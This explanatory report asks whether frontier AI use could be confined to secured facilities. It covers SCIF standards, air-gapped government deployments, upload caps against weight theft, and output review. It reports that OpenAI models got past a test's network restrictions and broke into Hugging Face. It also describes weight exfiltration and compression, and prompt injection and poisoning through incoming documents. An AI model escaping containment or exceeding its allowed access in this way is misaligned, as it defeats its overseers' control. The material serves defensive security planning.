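# Could frontier AI use be restricted to secured facilities, and at what cost?

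## What it means to confine AI use to secured facilities

Facility-only use means that people may use an AI model only while physically inside an approved secure facility. Governments already handle their most closely held intelligence this way. Analysts read it in guarded rooms, on computers with no outside connection, and leave their phones at the door. For AI, the rule would replace the usual practice of sending requests to a capable model over the internet from anywhere. Exactly what governments or companies secure, and against whom, would greatly affect whether they could impose such a rule on frontier models (the most capable ones of their time) and whether the gain in safety would justify the cost.

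The question became practical in 2026 because of AI models' ability to find flaws in software. In April the AI company Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release and gave it only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, "including some in every major operating system and web browser", according to the announcement, which the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. A vulnerability is a flaw that an intruder can use to make a program do what its makers never intended. Anthropic also reported thousands of zero-days, flaws still unknown to the software's makers, across critical infrastructure. Rosen and Covino wrote in *After Mythos*, a memo on national security policy, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reportedly shown similar abilities.

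Anthropic has since offered one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable is open to everybody but has safeguards. When Fable 5 came out in June, questions on some topics went to a weaker model instead, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Claude Mythos has some of the safeguards lifted, and organisations must apply for it through verification programmes for security and biomedical work, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explained in November. In June, the US government briefly imposed much tighter limits. Anthropic suspended all access to both models under an order citing national security, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A fortnight later, the government let the company supply some "trusted" American firms again,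 according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

By the end of November, Anthropic had added more restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful use, got better. He wrote that it had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson (2026) quoted both passages in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. These measures all limit who may use a model and when, while a facility-only rule would also limit where they may use it.

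### Weights, networks and secure rooms

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in files. The files can run to terabytes, but copying them is trivial for anyone with unrestricted access, as AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) pointed out, and whoever has a copy can run the model. A company that hosts a model itself can monitor how people use it, limit their requests, cut off abusers, update the safeguards or withdraw the model, as Toh and Jain note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machine. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not help much either, because a person with the weights can train the refusals away. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can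 download), for under $200 of computing.

Most users have no access to the model's weights. They have API (application programming interface) access, which means they send a request over a network to the owner's computers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Phone apps work in much the same way.

An air-gapped computer system has no connection to outside networks. An air gap is stricter than a firewall, which leaves a connection in place and filters what passes over it. Restrictions on a connection can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had got past the network restrictions on a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It later put the number of compromised services at four. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quoted security experts who thought that testing such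 models might now need a fully cordoned-off environment. They were worried about a model acting on its own. An air gap can help contain such a model without changing who its eventual customers are. Whether to confine those customers to secured facilities is a separate decision.

A SCIF, or Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, is a room or building that the US government has accredited for its most closely held intelligence. It must meet detailed construction rules, mostly meant to prevent eavesdropping. AI Frontiers describes SCIFs as having thick concrete walls, armed guards and air-gapped computers, with zones where staff may not carry phones, USB drives or fitness trackers. The work inside is compartmented, so few people can enter more than one area.

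### Three arrangements that go by the same name

People who speak of putting AI "in a SCIF" can mean different things. Suppose a security engineer asks an AI model to find exploitable flaws in a popular web browser. The model returns a description of a flaw and an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to take over a machine. The engineer wants the browser's makers to repair the flaw, but the exploit would also be useful to a criminal.

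Under *guarded hosting*, the weights sit in a heavily defended data centre, but the engineer works from an ordinary office and reaches the model through an API. The company may check the engineer's identity first, keep logs and block some requests. Project Glasswing worked this way. Participants paid $25 per million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) of input and $125 per million of output, and the model stayed with its host. Glasswing was a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users remote access to capabilities withheld from the public. Guarded hosting is not facility-only use, however well the weights are protected, because the answers arrive on the engineer's own computer.

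In *closed-room use*, the engineer works inside the secured area that holds the model's weights. In an early government case in May 2025, according to the essay *The classified frontier* (2026), an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory with armed security officers and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model. The weights were to be installed on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified, air-gapped network, where nobody can download a model from outside. The secured area can span several accredited sites if a classified network joins them behind a single air gap.

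Secured rooms can widen access to AI models as well as narrow it, depending on what the people in them could do before. Some AI safety researchers want to use such rooms to give outside auditors deep access to models that owners are afraid to hand over. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes that auditors leave their phones and belongings at the door and then have full access inside. The protection comes largely from limiting how much information they can take out. With only a screen and a keyboard, they can take out what they remember or copy by hand, which is slow and prone to error, while a USB port would let them take whole files. The post also describes a less strict version, in which the auditor connects to the company's research system through a stripped-down laptop with no USB port or printer output, which the company can lock remotely if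 the auditor behaves oddly. The post suggests that these arrangements could help academic researchers who currently get no such access.

*Full confinement* adds output review, in which somebody inspects whatever the engineer has produced before it may leave. With the browser, a reviewer might send the description of the flaw to the browser's makers and keep the exploit inside. In a closed room without review, the guards control who may question the model, but the engineer may carry the answers out through any channel the facility allows for ordinary work. Review closes those channels, but it takes time and labour because the reviewer has to understand the material well enough to judge it. It also cannot stop the engineer from leaving with the location of the flaw in memory.

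### Four dangers

Theft of the weights would do the most lasting harm of anything that could go wrong with the flaw-finding model. A foreign intelligence service with a copy could use it against any browser, operating system or industrial controller for years, with nobody logging the requests. AI Frontiers describes the attackers to expect at this level as organisations of a thousand people or more. While their hackers work on the network, others recruit the defender's staff, tamper with hardware before delivery or study a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. An air gap protects against the network attack but not the others. An attacker could also copy some of the model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers. This takes a great many answers, which are far easier to collect through an API than from a screen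 in a guarded room.

*Misuse by an outsider* does not require stealing the model. A criminal can open an account under a false name or steal a customer's password, word the request so that the safeguards miss it, and have the hosted model write the exploit. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos and its pause on new releases are both responses to this danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether somebody can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on which safeguards its developers build and how they test them. If that is right, better safeguards may be enough. Confining use to a secured facility would instead remove remote access, so people who cannot enter the facility could not send the model any request, but honest customers would lose remote access too.

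*Misuse or leaking by an authorised user* covers both the insider who sells an exploit and the one who talks about it carelessly. Anne Neuberger, who was chief risk officer of the US National Security Agency after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked its files, told AI Frontiers that the agency "had to recognize that trusted insiders could pose real threats". It began to require two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks. Confining AI use to a facility leaves fewer users to watch and gives them slower ways to take material out. But those users may well get the model with its safeguards off, since the facility exists so that they can do dangerous work, and one bad insider could then do more harm than a customer using the public version.

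The last concern is the *spread of the dangerous result itself*. Once the exploit exists, people can use it without the model. It may be a page of code or an idea short enough to remember, and it can get out through a leak or through proper use. The browser's makers have to be told about a flaw before they can fix it, and once they publish the fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. Output reviewers therefore have to release the useful part of an answer while withholding the harmful part, and for software flaws the two overlap heavily. Software is easier in one respect, because an exploit loses most of its value once people install the fix, whereas a recipe for a pathogen would not become obsolete in that way.

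None of the three arrangements prevents a different model from finding the same flaw. Anthropic wrote of Mythos in April that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Confining one company's model delays their spread, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind other developers are, including those who publish their weights.

### The main positions

People in both Washington and Silicon Valley have called for a "Manhattan Project for AI", and AI Frontiers described what one would involve. The weights would be kept in data centres modelled on SCIFs, with their own servers and no outside connection. Investigators would search the hardware supply chain for back doors, and staff would undergo background checks that can take months or years, followed by continual monitoring. The argument for these measures is that if advanced models come to rival nuclear weapons in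 strategic importance, rival states will consider almost any effort to steal them worthwhile, and ordinary corporate security will not stop them. The analogy is weaker for the use of AI, because wartime Los Alamos built a weapon for a single government, whereas a model that finds browser flaws does the most good when many software makers can use it.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, much as the government already classifies nuclear facilities and sets biosafety levels for laboratories, and attach safeguards to each level. Under such a system, confinement could be required only for models at the highest level.

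Sella Nevo would isolate far fewer people than the Manhattan model does. Nevo is the lead author of a report from RAND, a research organisation, that grades the protection of weights from SL1, against amateurs, to SL5, against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Even at SL5, he told AI Frontiers, moving a whole company into a SCIF is "very, very far from what's actually being suggested". Most work in an AI laboratory needs no direct read access to the full weights, so only the small groups who work on them directly would face the harsh conditions. The same reasoning, applied to customers, favours guarded hosting. Toh and Jain propose a similar arrangement, in which vetted organisations use even the most capable models through hosted interfaces, with identity checks, logs and access that can be revoked. But Nevo also said that there was no reliable way to connect an AI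 system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract sensitive information from it, including the weights. Someone who considers theft the greatest danger could take that as a reason for stricter isolation than he suggests.

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that if top engineers were told to live in rural North Dakota, "they're going to go work at a startup". He was talking about people who build models, but customers can also leave, by switching to a rival's API or running an open-weight model on their own machines. 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Ball also worried that testing and access might gradually move into classified government channels, leaving a few state institutions in control of the best models. By then he was joining OpenAI to build a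 policy team, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. OpenAI sells the kind of access that such a move would cut off, so Ball has an interest in the matter, though that doesn't determine whether his civil-liberties concern is valid.

Other critics object to milder restrictions too. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* accepts that keeping malicious actors out may be part of the answer, but calls the present approach excessive. It argues that this approach concentrates power over AI in a few Silicon Valley companies and diverts money and attention from hardening the systems attackers will target. Secured facilities would strengthen the first objection, since they admit fewer people than an API does. Their effect on the second depends on whether the people inside spend their time finding flaws for others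 to fix, and on how quickly reviewers release the findings.

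## How classified computing works and how AI models run inside it

US government scientists and analysts already use frontier AI models on classified networks, so there are working examples of the technical side of facility-only use. But these users had clearances, guarded buildings and secret work before they got the models, and most customers of an AI company have none of these.

### A working day

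Suppose the security engineer from the browser example has to use the flaw-finding model in a US intelligence agency's SCIF. Long before the first visit, investigators check the engineer's background for debts, foreign ties, dishonesty and anything else that might lead a person to sell secrets or give in to blackmail. SCIFs protect Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), and *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008) sets the standards for who may see it. The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

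A clearance alone does not entitle the engineer to read any particular file. The engineer must also have a *need to know*, meaning that the job requires the material, and must then be briefed into each relevant compartment, a body of information with its own list of permitted people. Compartments limit how much one disloyal employee can give away. If a general-purpose AI model can search files from several compartments, the system has to check each user's permissions before every answer. Otherwise the model could reveal secrets from one compartment to a user who is cleared only for another.

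On arrival, the engineer leaves their phone, smartwatch and laptop outside, usually in a locker by the entrance. A phone has a camera, a microphone, a radio and storage, and someone else may control it without the owner knowing. Even a smartphone's motion sensor can be enough to log what a person types, according to an Air Force manual on the building-standards website WBDG.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) requires a SCIF to have one main entrance, with an access-control device for the working day and a high-security combination lock. Its doors must close automatically, and the closers can't have a setting that holds them open. These measures keep strangers out and make it harder for an employee to let one in by leaving a door open. The ban on electronics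 has exceptions, because the same document includes a procedure for approving some portable devices.

The other people in the room may not be authorised to see the engineer's work, so the engineer sits in a compartmented area, where screens showing restricted material may not face the main door or a shared workspace. If turning the monitor isn't enough, a polarised filter blocks the view from the side. Some of these areas are only for computer work, and people may not discuss the material aloud or store it there. Discussion requires a room that keeps sound in. Where people store material under strict accounting, everyone with free access must be briefed on every compartment in the room, and visitors who haven't been briefed may enter only after staff have locked the material away.

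The engineer then logs in to a workstation on an isolated network. A personal login stops one employee from using another's permissions, and a record of each account's activity helps investigators if material leaks. Isolation keeps out intruders on the internet and prevents the engineer from emailing a file home. The AI model may feel ordinary to use. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, based on a visit to Los Alamos in January 2026, described scientists using OpenAI's model from their desktop computers much as people use chatbots elsewhere.

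By the afternoon, the model has found a flaw that the engineer needs to report to the browser's makers. The workstation has no connection to their network, so the engineer requests a transfer, and an authorised person reviews the file and moves it across. The reviewer must catch any secrets that the engineer included by mistake or that someone hid on purpose. Before leaving, the engineer locks notes and removable drives in a safe, and the last person out sets the alarm.

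### What makes a room a SCIF

The main rule for the building is Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), published as ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). Under it, agencies may process, store, use or discuss sensitive compartmented information (SCI) only in an accredited facility (SCIF), and every SCIF must meet uniform physical and technical standards. The rule does not cover all classified information. Secret and even top secret information does not necessarily need a SCIF, according to a 2013 military text, since replaced, in the standards library EverySpec. A government that confined an AI model to secret-level networks could therefore use many rooms that fall short of the SCIF standard.

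The perimeter has to be continuous across the walls, floor, ceiling and every door, window, pipe and duct. The standard wall design from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center is three layers of ⅝-inch plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound-absorbing fill between the studs and sealant along the top and bottom. Builders finish and paint the wall from the true floor to the true ceiling, including the part that a false ceiling would hide, which makes tampering easier to spot. The thick concrete walls of popular descriptions are closer to the specification for a vault, which is eight inches of reinforced concrete.

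Stronger walls have a layer of steel mesh or plywood to slow a break-in. Air ducts with openings larger than 96 square inches need steel bars, a grille or closely spaced baffles to keep people from crawling in. Windows must not open, and those within 18 feet of the ground need alarms and protection against forced entry.

*Sound protection* keeps people outside from overhearing conversations. *Radio shielding* protects against eavesdropping on the faint electromagnetic signals that computers, screens and cables give off. A listener with the right equipment can sometimes reconstruct data from these signals. The government calls both this problem and the defences against it TEMPEST. The defences include foil inside the walls, filters on cables, and distance between wires that carry secret data and wires that do not. Not every SCIF needs foil. A certified specialist reviews the plans and decides,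 based partly on how much signal would reach the edge of the area that the agency controls.

The walls and locks are there to buy time, and the alarm brings guards before that time runs out. Within the United States, the permitted response time depends on how people store the material:

| How staff leave material when the room is empty | Other protection around the SCIF | Guards must respond within |
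|---|---|---|
| Closed storage: locked in approved safes | Not required | 15 minutes |
| Open storage: left out in the room | At least one further layer | 15 minutes |
| Open storage: left out in the room | None | 5 minutes |

The additional layer can be a fence with a controlled gate, a building with its own access controls, alarmed offices around the SCIF, or a military base with a response force. A site that held model weights would presumably have to meet the open-storage rules, because staff cannot lock a rack of running servers in a safe at night. A room with only terminals that store nothing might qualify for less strict rules.

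The specification already has categories with lighter requirements. In a *secure working area*, people may handle SCI but not store it. A temporary version needs no special construction if people use it for SCI for less than 40 hours a month and it is accredited for no more than a year. If officials approve it for secret conversations, it must also meet the sound standards. An agency whose staff needed a restricted model only occasionally might be able to start with rooms like these if it could bring a suitable network connection into them.

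A suitable room becomes a SCIF when the head of an intelligence agency, or an official acting for the head, accredits it after checking that it meets the standards. The process begins before construction, when the accrediting official reviews the design and a security plan for the building site. Builders should be American companies employing US citizens, because a listening device is easiest to hide while the walls are open. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also warns that manufacturers may be wrong when they claim their ready-made containers meet SCIF standards.

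An agency can waive a standard when its mission requires it, but ODNI does not let the accrediting official approve the waiver. A SCIF without waivers must be available to other agencies, and ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010) sets the criteria for sharing. An AI programme that served several agencies could therefore put terminals in rooms they already have. A private company has no comparable supply of rooms and cannot accredit one for SCI by itself. A draft standard for protecting model weights at SL5 adapts much of ICD 705 for companies but lets a company's own chief security officer accredit its rooms, which makes accreditation less independent than under the government's system.

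### Isolated networks, classified clouds and gateways

Encrypted lines connect a classified network's accredited sites, so an engineer can sit in one city and work on a computer in another. The US government uses separate networks for different levels of secrecy, and a desk in a secure building may have a computer for each network.

Cloud companies have adapted their services to this arrangement. A cloud region is a group of data centres from which a provider rents out computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, among others, also run regions for classified work, with cleared staff and no connection to the public internet, so agencies can rent computing without building a data centre for each project. *Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026), a paper for the security training organisation SANS, describes isolation in such systems as "a control objective rather than a fixed condition". In practice, the owner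 has to keep checking that the separation works, because the absence of one particular cable doesn't prove it.

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, grades cloud services by Impact Level. The lower levels cover public information and sensitive but unclassified information. Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers storing and processing information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Officials also use the term Impact Level 7 for more sensitive classified systems, but Breaking Defense (2026) calls that label semi-official. An IL6 approval shows that a service may handle secret data, but not whether all its users work in a SCIF.

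Work on these networks still depends on material from outside, such as software updates, news and scientific papers. Agencies bring it in through guarded gateways called *cross-domain solutions*. The simplest is a data diode, a device with a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, so data can physically travel in only one direction. A diode pointed inward lets files into the secret network without letting any data out.

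Traffic in the other direction needs a filter. A typical filter opens the file, checks that it is the type its name indicates, removes hidden content, searches for classification markings and passes doubtful cases to a person. Filters work best on material with a rigid format, such as a table of sensor readings, where the software can check each field against a list of permitted values. Most of what AI models produce is free text and code, which have no such list.

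Incoming material also creates a problem specific to AI, because a document that is harmless to a conventional computer may contain instructions that trick a model into misbehaving, or text that corrupts a model trained on it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose keeping all outside data in a separate staging area until software and a human reviewer have both checked it. They acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect such attacks by sophisticated attackers. Their design also goes further than a data diode by physically limiting bandwidth, so that the model's weights could not leave quickly even if other defences failed. Staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted media.

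### Frontier models already on classified systems

The best-documented case is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where staff design and maintain nuclear weapons. In early 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or a related reasoning model on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. In May, OpenAI delivered the weights of o3 in the locked briefcases described earlier.

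On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 on a classified network. Scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia shared the machine, which has 2,560 of the combined processors that run the model. Their research included plutonium ageing and guardrails against biological threats. Vox reports that they can also use the machine to simulate how a weapon behaves under different stresses, using data from more than 1,000 past nuclear tests. They could not have used a public chatbot with this data, so the closed system let them do more with AI.

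Neither account gives the number of users. OpenAI's figure of about 15,000 scientists covers all the national laboratories, so it is weak evidence of how many people have access to Venado. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he said.

The accounts differ slightly on timing. Vox reports that scientists used the model for general research until Venado moved to the secure network in August, while the laboratory says the move happened "earlier this year". The move cut off a number of research projects on the machine. According to Vox, this was a major reason for planning two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration was still presenting plans for both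 (NNSA, 2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise is to build them with NVIDIA's chips.

Anthropic's models have probably had wider use. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced a custom set of models that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using. Access was limited to people who work in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cited an unnamed person familiar with the product as saying that the models could run in top secret environments. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Claude was "extensively deployed" for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation, and that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified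 networks. Anthropic's claim to be first holds only among developers that deploy their own models, because Microsoft had announced an isolated version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in 2024.

The Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in mid-2025, for national security work in general. Its relationship with Anthropic broke down the following winter because the company would not allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for these measures "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).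 The Pentagon also cancelled Anthropic's contract, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). By April, a federal court in San Francisco had ruled for Anthropic, and the company could keep working with other agencies. It still could not take part in new Pentagon contracts, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified use on 27 February. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced deals with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight were to deploy AI on IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts while others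 were still settling the details. The list therefore shows what the Pentagon had agreed to, much of which may not have been running yet. The list doesn't include model names, so it doesn't establish which version of Gemini, if any, was in classified use by then.

The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* also reported that over 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, in five months. The release gives no separate figure for classified systems. Approval is slow even for unclassified work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the platform on 9 February, but the Pentagon approved it only at the end of August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

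These cases leave little doubt that a frontier model can serve large organisations from behind an air gap. They are weaker evidence that a model companies need could be confined this way, because no agency had to accredit rooms for a browser maker's staff or run background checks on them before they could send a first request. The models were not confined either. The public could still use o3 over the internet while Los Alamos used it for classified work, so nobody outside the laboratory lost access.

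### How isolation changes the model's work

An ordinary user gets a new version of a model as soon as the developer switches it on. On a closed network, staff have to bring in the weights for each new version on physical media or through a gateway, check them, install them and test the system again. In August 2025, Los Alamos announced that it was running OpenAI's "latest" reasoning model, three weeks after OpenAI had released GPT-5 to the public. A delay of a few weeks is tolerable for plutonium research, but it would matter more to the browser's defenders if criminals outside could already use a newer model.

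The model also loses live access to the internet, so it cannot search the web, read current documentation, download missing software or use services hosted outside the network. Administrators can make up for some of this by copying reference works and software libraries into the network, but the copies go out of date.

This is a bigger problem for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with software tools, than for chatbots. An agent looking for the browser flaw needs the browser's source code, programs to build it and machines on which to test an attack, all inside the network. It can then work for hours without the internet, but it will stop if it needs a component that nobody brought in. The network's computing capacity also limits how many agents can run at once, because a closed site cannot use a public cloud for extra capacity when demand is high.

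A misbehaving agent behind an air gap may still reach other machines on the closed network, and those hold secrets. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore divide the network itself. The weights would stay in enclaves that run only tested and digitally signed code, and AI models would carry out any experiments in confined areas elsewhere on the network.

A developer's ability to monitor for misuse depends on who runs the system. In an April 2026 filing, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, the company has no visibility into it, no technical means of controlling it and no "kill switch", according to Axios. It added that the Pentagon could test a model before using it. Anthropic had a reason to stress its lack of control, because it was answering the charge that it might interfere with military systems. But its account fits how an air gap works,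 since the developer receives no logs if no data leaves the network.

This weakens any rule the developer sets for the model's use. Anthropic's policy lets selected government bodies use Claude for some foreign intelligence analysis but still bans weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations, according to a passage a commenter quoted on *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. A developer that cannot see the requests has to rely on the customer to obey such bans and on any refusals it trained into the model before delivery.

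OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement for its Pentagon deployment, in which the service runs only in the cloud and OpenAI itself operates the safeguards. The company can update its misuse classifiers, and its cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved. It refused to put models on "edge devices", meaning equipment in the field such as drones, where it could not supervise them this way. OpenAI was defending a controversial contract when it published this description, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. If it works as described, a developer can still oversee its models behind an air gap, provided it has its own cleared people and software inside.

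Oversight from inside a classified network would still be narrower than a company's oversight of its public service, where it can compare requests from all its customers and notice, for example, that several accounts are working on parts of the same attack. Staff on a classified network can't freely send logs to colleagues outside, so each network would have to detect such patterns mostly from its own traffic.

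## What can leave the room: weights, answers and knowledge

A closed facility protects a large file much better than a small one. The weights of a frontier model can fill a terabyte or more, while an exploit for a web browser might fill 50 kilobytes, and the engineer who found the flaw could give its location in one sentence. Operators can make a terabyte very slow to remove without disrupting ordinary work, but the same measures hardly delay the exploit and can't stop the engineer from telling someone where the flaw is.

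### Capping the outgoing data

A thief can usually send emails and source code out over an ordinary connection in minutes. Model weights are much larger, and in 2024 Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that defenders could use their size to make them harder to steal. If the only connection out of a data centre is slow enough, an intruder who controls every computer inside still cannot send the weights out in a useful time.

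This is the reasoning behind the bandwidth limit, SC-7(10), in the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues. Hardware at the edge of the enclave that holds the weights limits how many bits can flow out each second, so nobody has to understand the traffic for the limit to work. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contrasts a related technique, which limits only the amount and rate of communication, with a network tap, which usually has to analyse the content.

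The time a file needs to get out is its size divided by the rate:

time = size ÷ rate

File sizes are usually given in bytes and connection speeds in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so a one-terabyte file is 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, the file would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to leave. Thiergart and colleagues let each operator set the rate, so the rates and sizes below are only illustrative. The adapter in the table is a small add-on file that specialises a model for one subject.

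| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 100 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| The same weights, compressed sixteenfold | 62.5 gigabytes | 6 days | 58 days |
| An adapter | 100 megabytes | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| An exploit | 50 kilobytes | 0.4 seconds | 4 seconds |

The table includes compressed weights because Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, found that a thief could shrink weights by up to sixteen times with little loss. An operator therefore needs a wide safety margin. But an attacker can rarely use the whole connection, because legitimate answers would stop and somebody would notice. An attacker who used only a tenth of a 1-megabit connection would need two and a half years to steal the uncompressed terabyte.

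The cap also has to be high enough to carry the model's answers. If each user receives 100 tokens a second while the model is writing, at four bytes per token, each needs 3,200 bits per second. A cap of 1 megabit per second is then enough for about 310 people at once, and a cap of 100 kilobits per second for about 31. A facility with a few hundred desks could work within the higher cap, especially since people spend much of their time reading and typing.

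Thiergart and colleagues say their cap assumes that the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where they are not, the operator needs other controls. A large public service would not meet this assumption. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 blog post, gives a rough estimate that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day, about the size of one frontier model. A connection fast enough for all that text, at about 93 megabits per second, could also carry the weights out in a day. Commenters on the post thought that the daily output and the model size might both be several times higher, which would leave the ratio much the same. Facility-only use would therefore make a cap far more practical, because the service would have fewer users and need to send fewer answers.

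Operators can also reduce the amount of data that has to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, sending summaries instead of full data, and moving data-heavy work into the enclave. Greenblatt proposed compressing the text using a weaker model that runs on both sides of the boundary. Since both copies predict the same next words, the sender only has to transmit enough to correct the predictions. By the blog post's calculation, this kind of compression could extend the one day for a public service to about ten days, and asking the model to shorten its answers could extend it to about twenty.

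Greenblatt would also put approved researchers in a building next to the data centre, with one limit on data leaving the data centre and another on data leaving their building. In this form of closed-room use, the model's answers cross the inner boundary to reach the researchers' screens, and only material they need elsewhere has to cross the outer one.

Upload limits don't stop anyone from carrying out a drive, so guards still have to search people and control the encrypted media that staff use for large transfers. Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, guessed that there was a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply guarantee the weights against any thief who did not get past physical security, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful defence without guaranteeing this. An intruder could also run the model unmonitored inside the data centre and send out only the exploits, which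 would upload in seconds despite the limit.

AI companies have begun to use such limits. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced preliminary ones, which the company aimed eventually to make so tight that a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected. The limits were still among the ten protections for weights that Anthropic listed in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the company's report on the security blog rud.is. But Anthropic designs these protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, not sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-day exploits. Its experience therefore shows that a company can run some kind of cap while serving the public, but is poor evidence that the cap would stop an intelligence service.

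### Output review at the Census Bureau

For small files, someone has to check the contents. The US Census Bureau has long done this because it lets outside researchers study confidential records about people and companies in secure rooms called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs). The network had grown to 31 centres by 2019 (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023, *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*). The centres hold no records. Researchers use terminals that connect to the Bureau's servers and have no hard drives or internet access. Some projects now qualify for remote access, but most of the rules are still written for in-person visits.

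No data or results may leave a centre until the Bureau has approved them. The researcher prepares a request containing the results, the programs that produced them, and counts of the people or firms behind each number. The centre's administrator checks it, then a disclosure avoidance officer reviews it and usually makes the decision. Difficult cases go to a Disclosure Review Board, which meets on Mondays, according to FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024).

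Reviewers can settle most questions by counting. Each estimate must rest on a minimum number of people or firms, and in business data a few large firms must not dominate the sample. Published figures can have at most four significant digits. Reviewers also consider groups that a reader could work out by comparing two sets of results. They add up everything a project has released from the same sample, because somebody could combine many harmless tables to reconstruct the underlying records. This also prevents researchers from avoiding the board by splitting a large request into small ones.

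Program code gets a quicker check if it contains no data. A line that selects incomes above 100,000 will usually pass, but one that selects incomes above 104,326 will not, because such a precise figure probably came from the confidential records.

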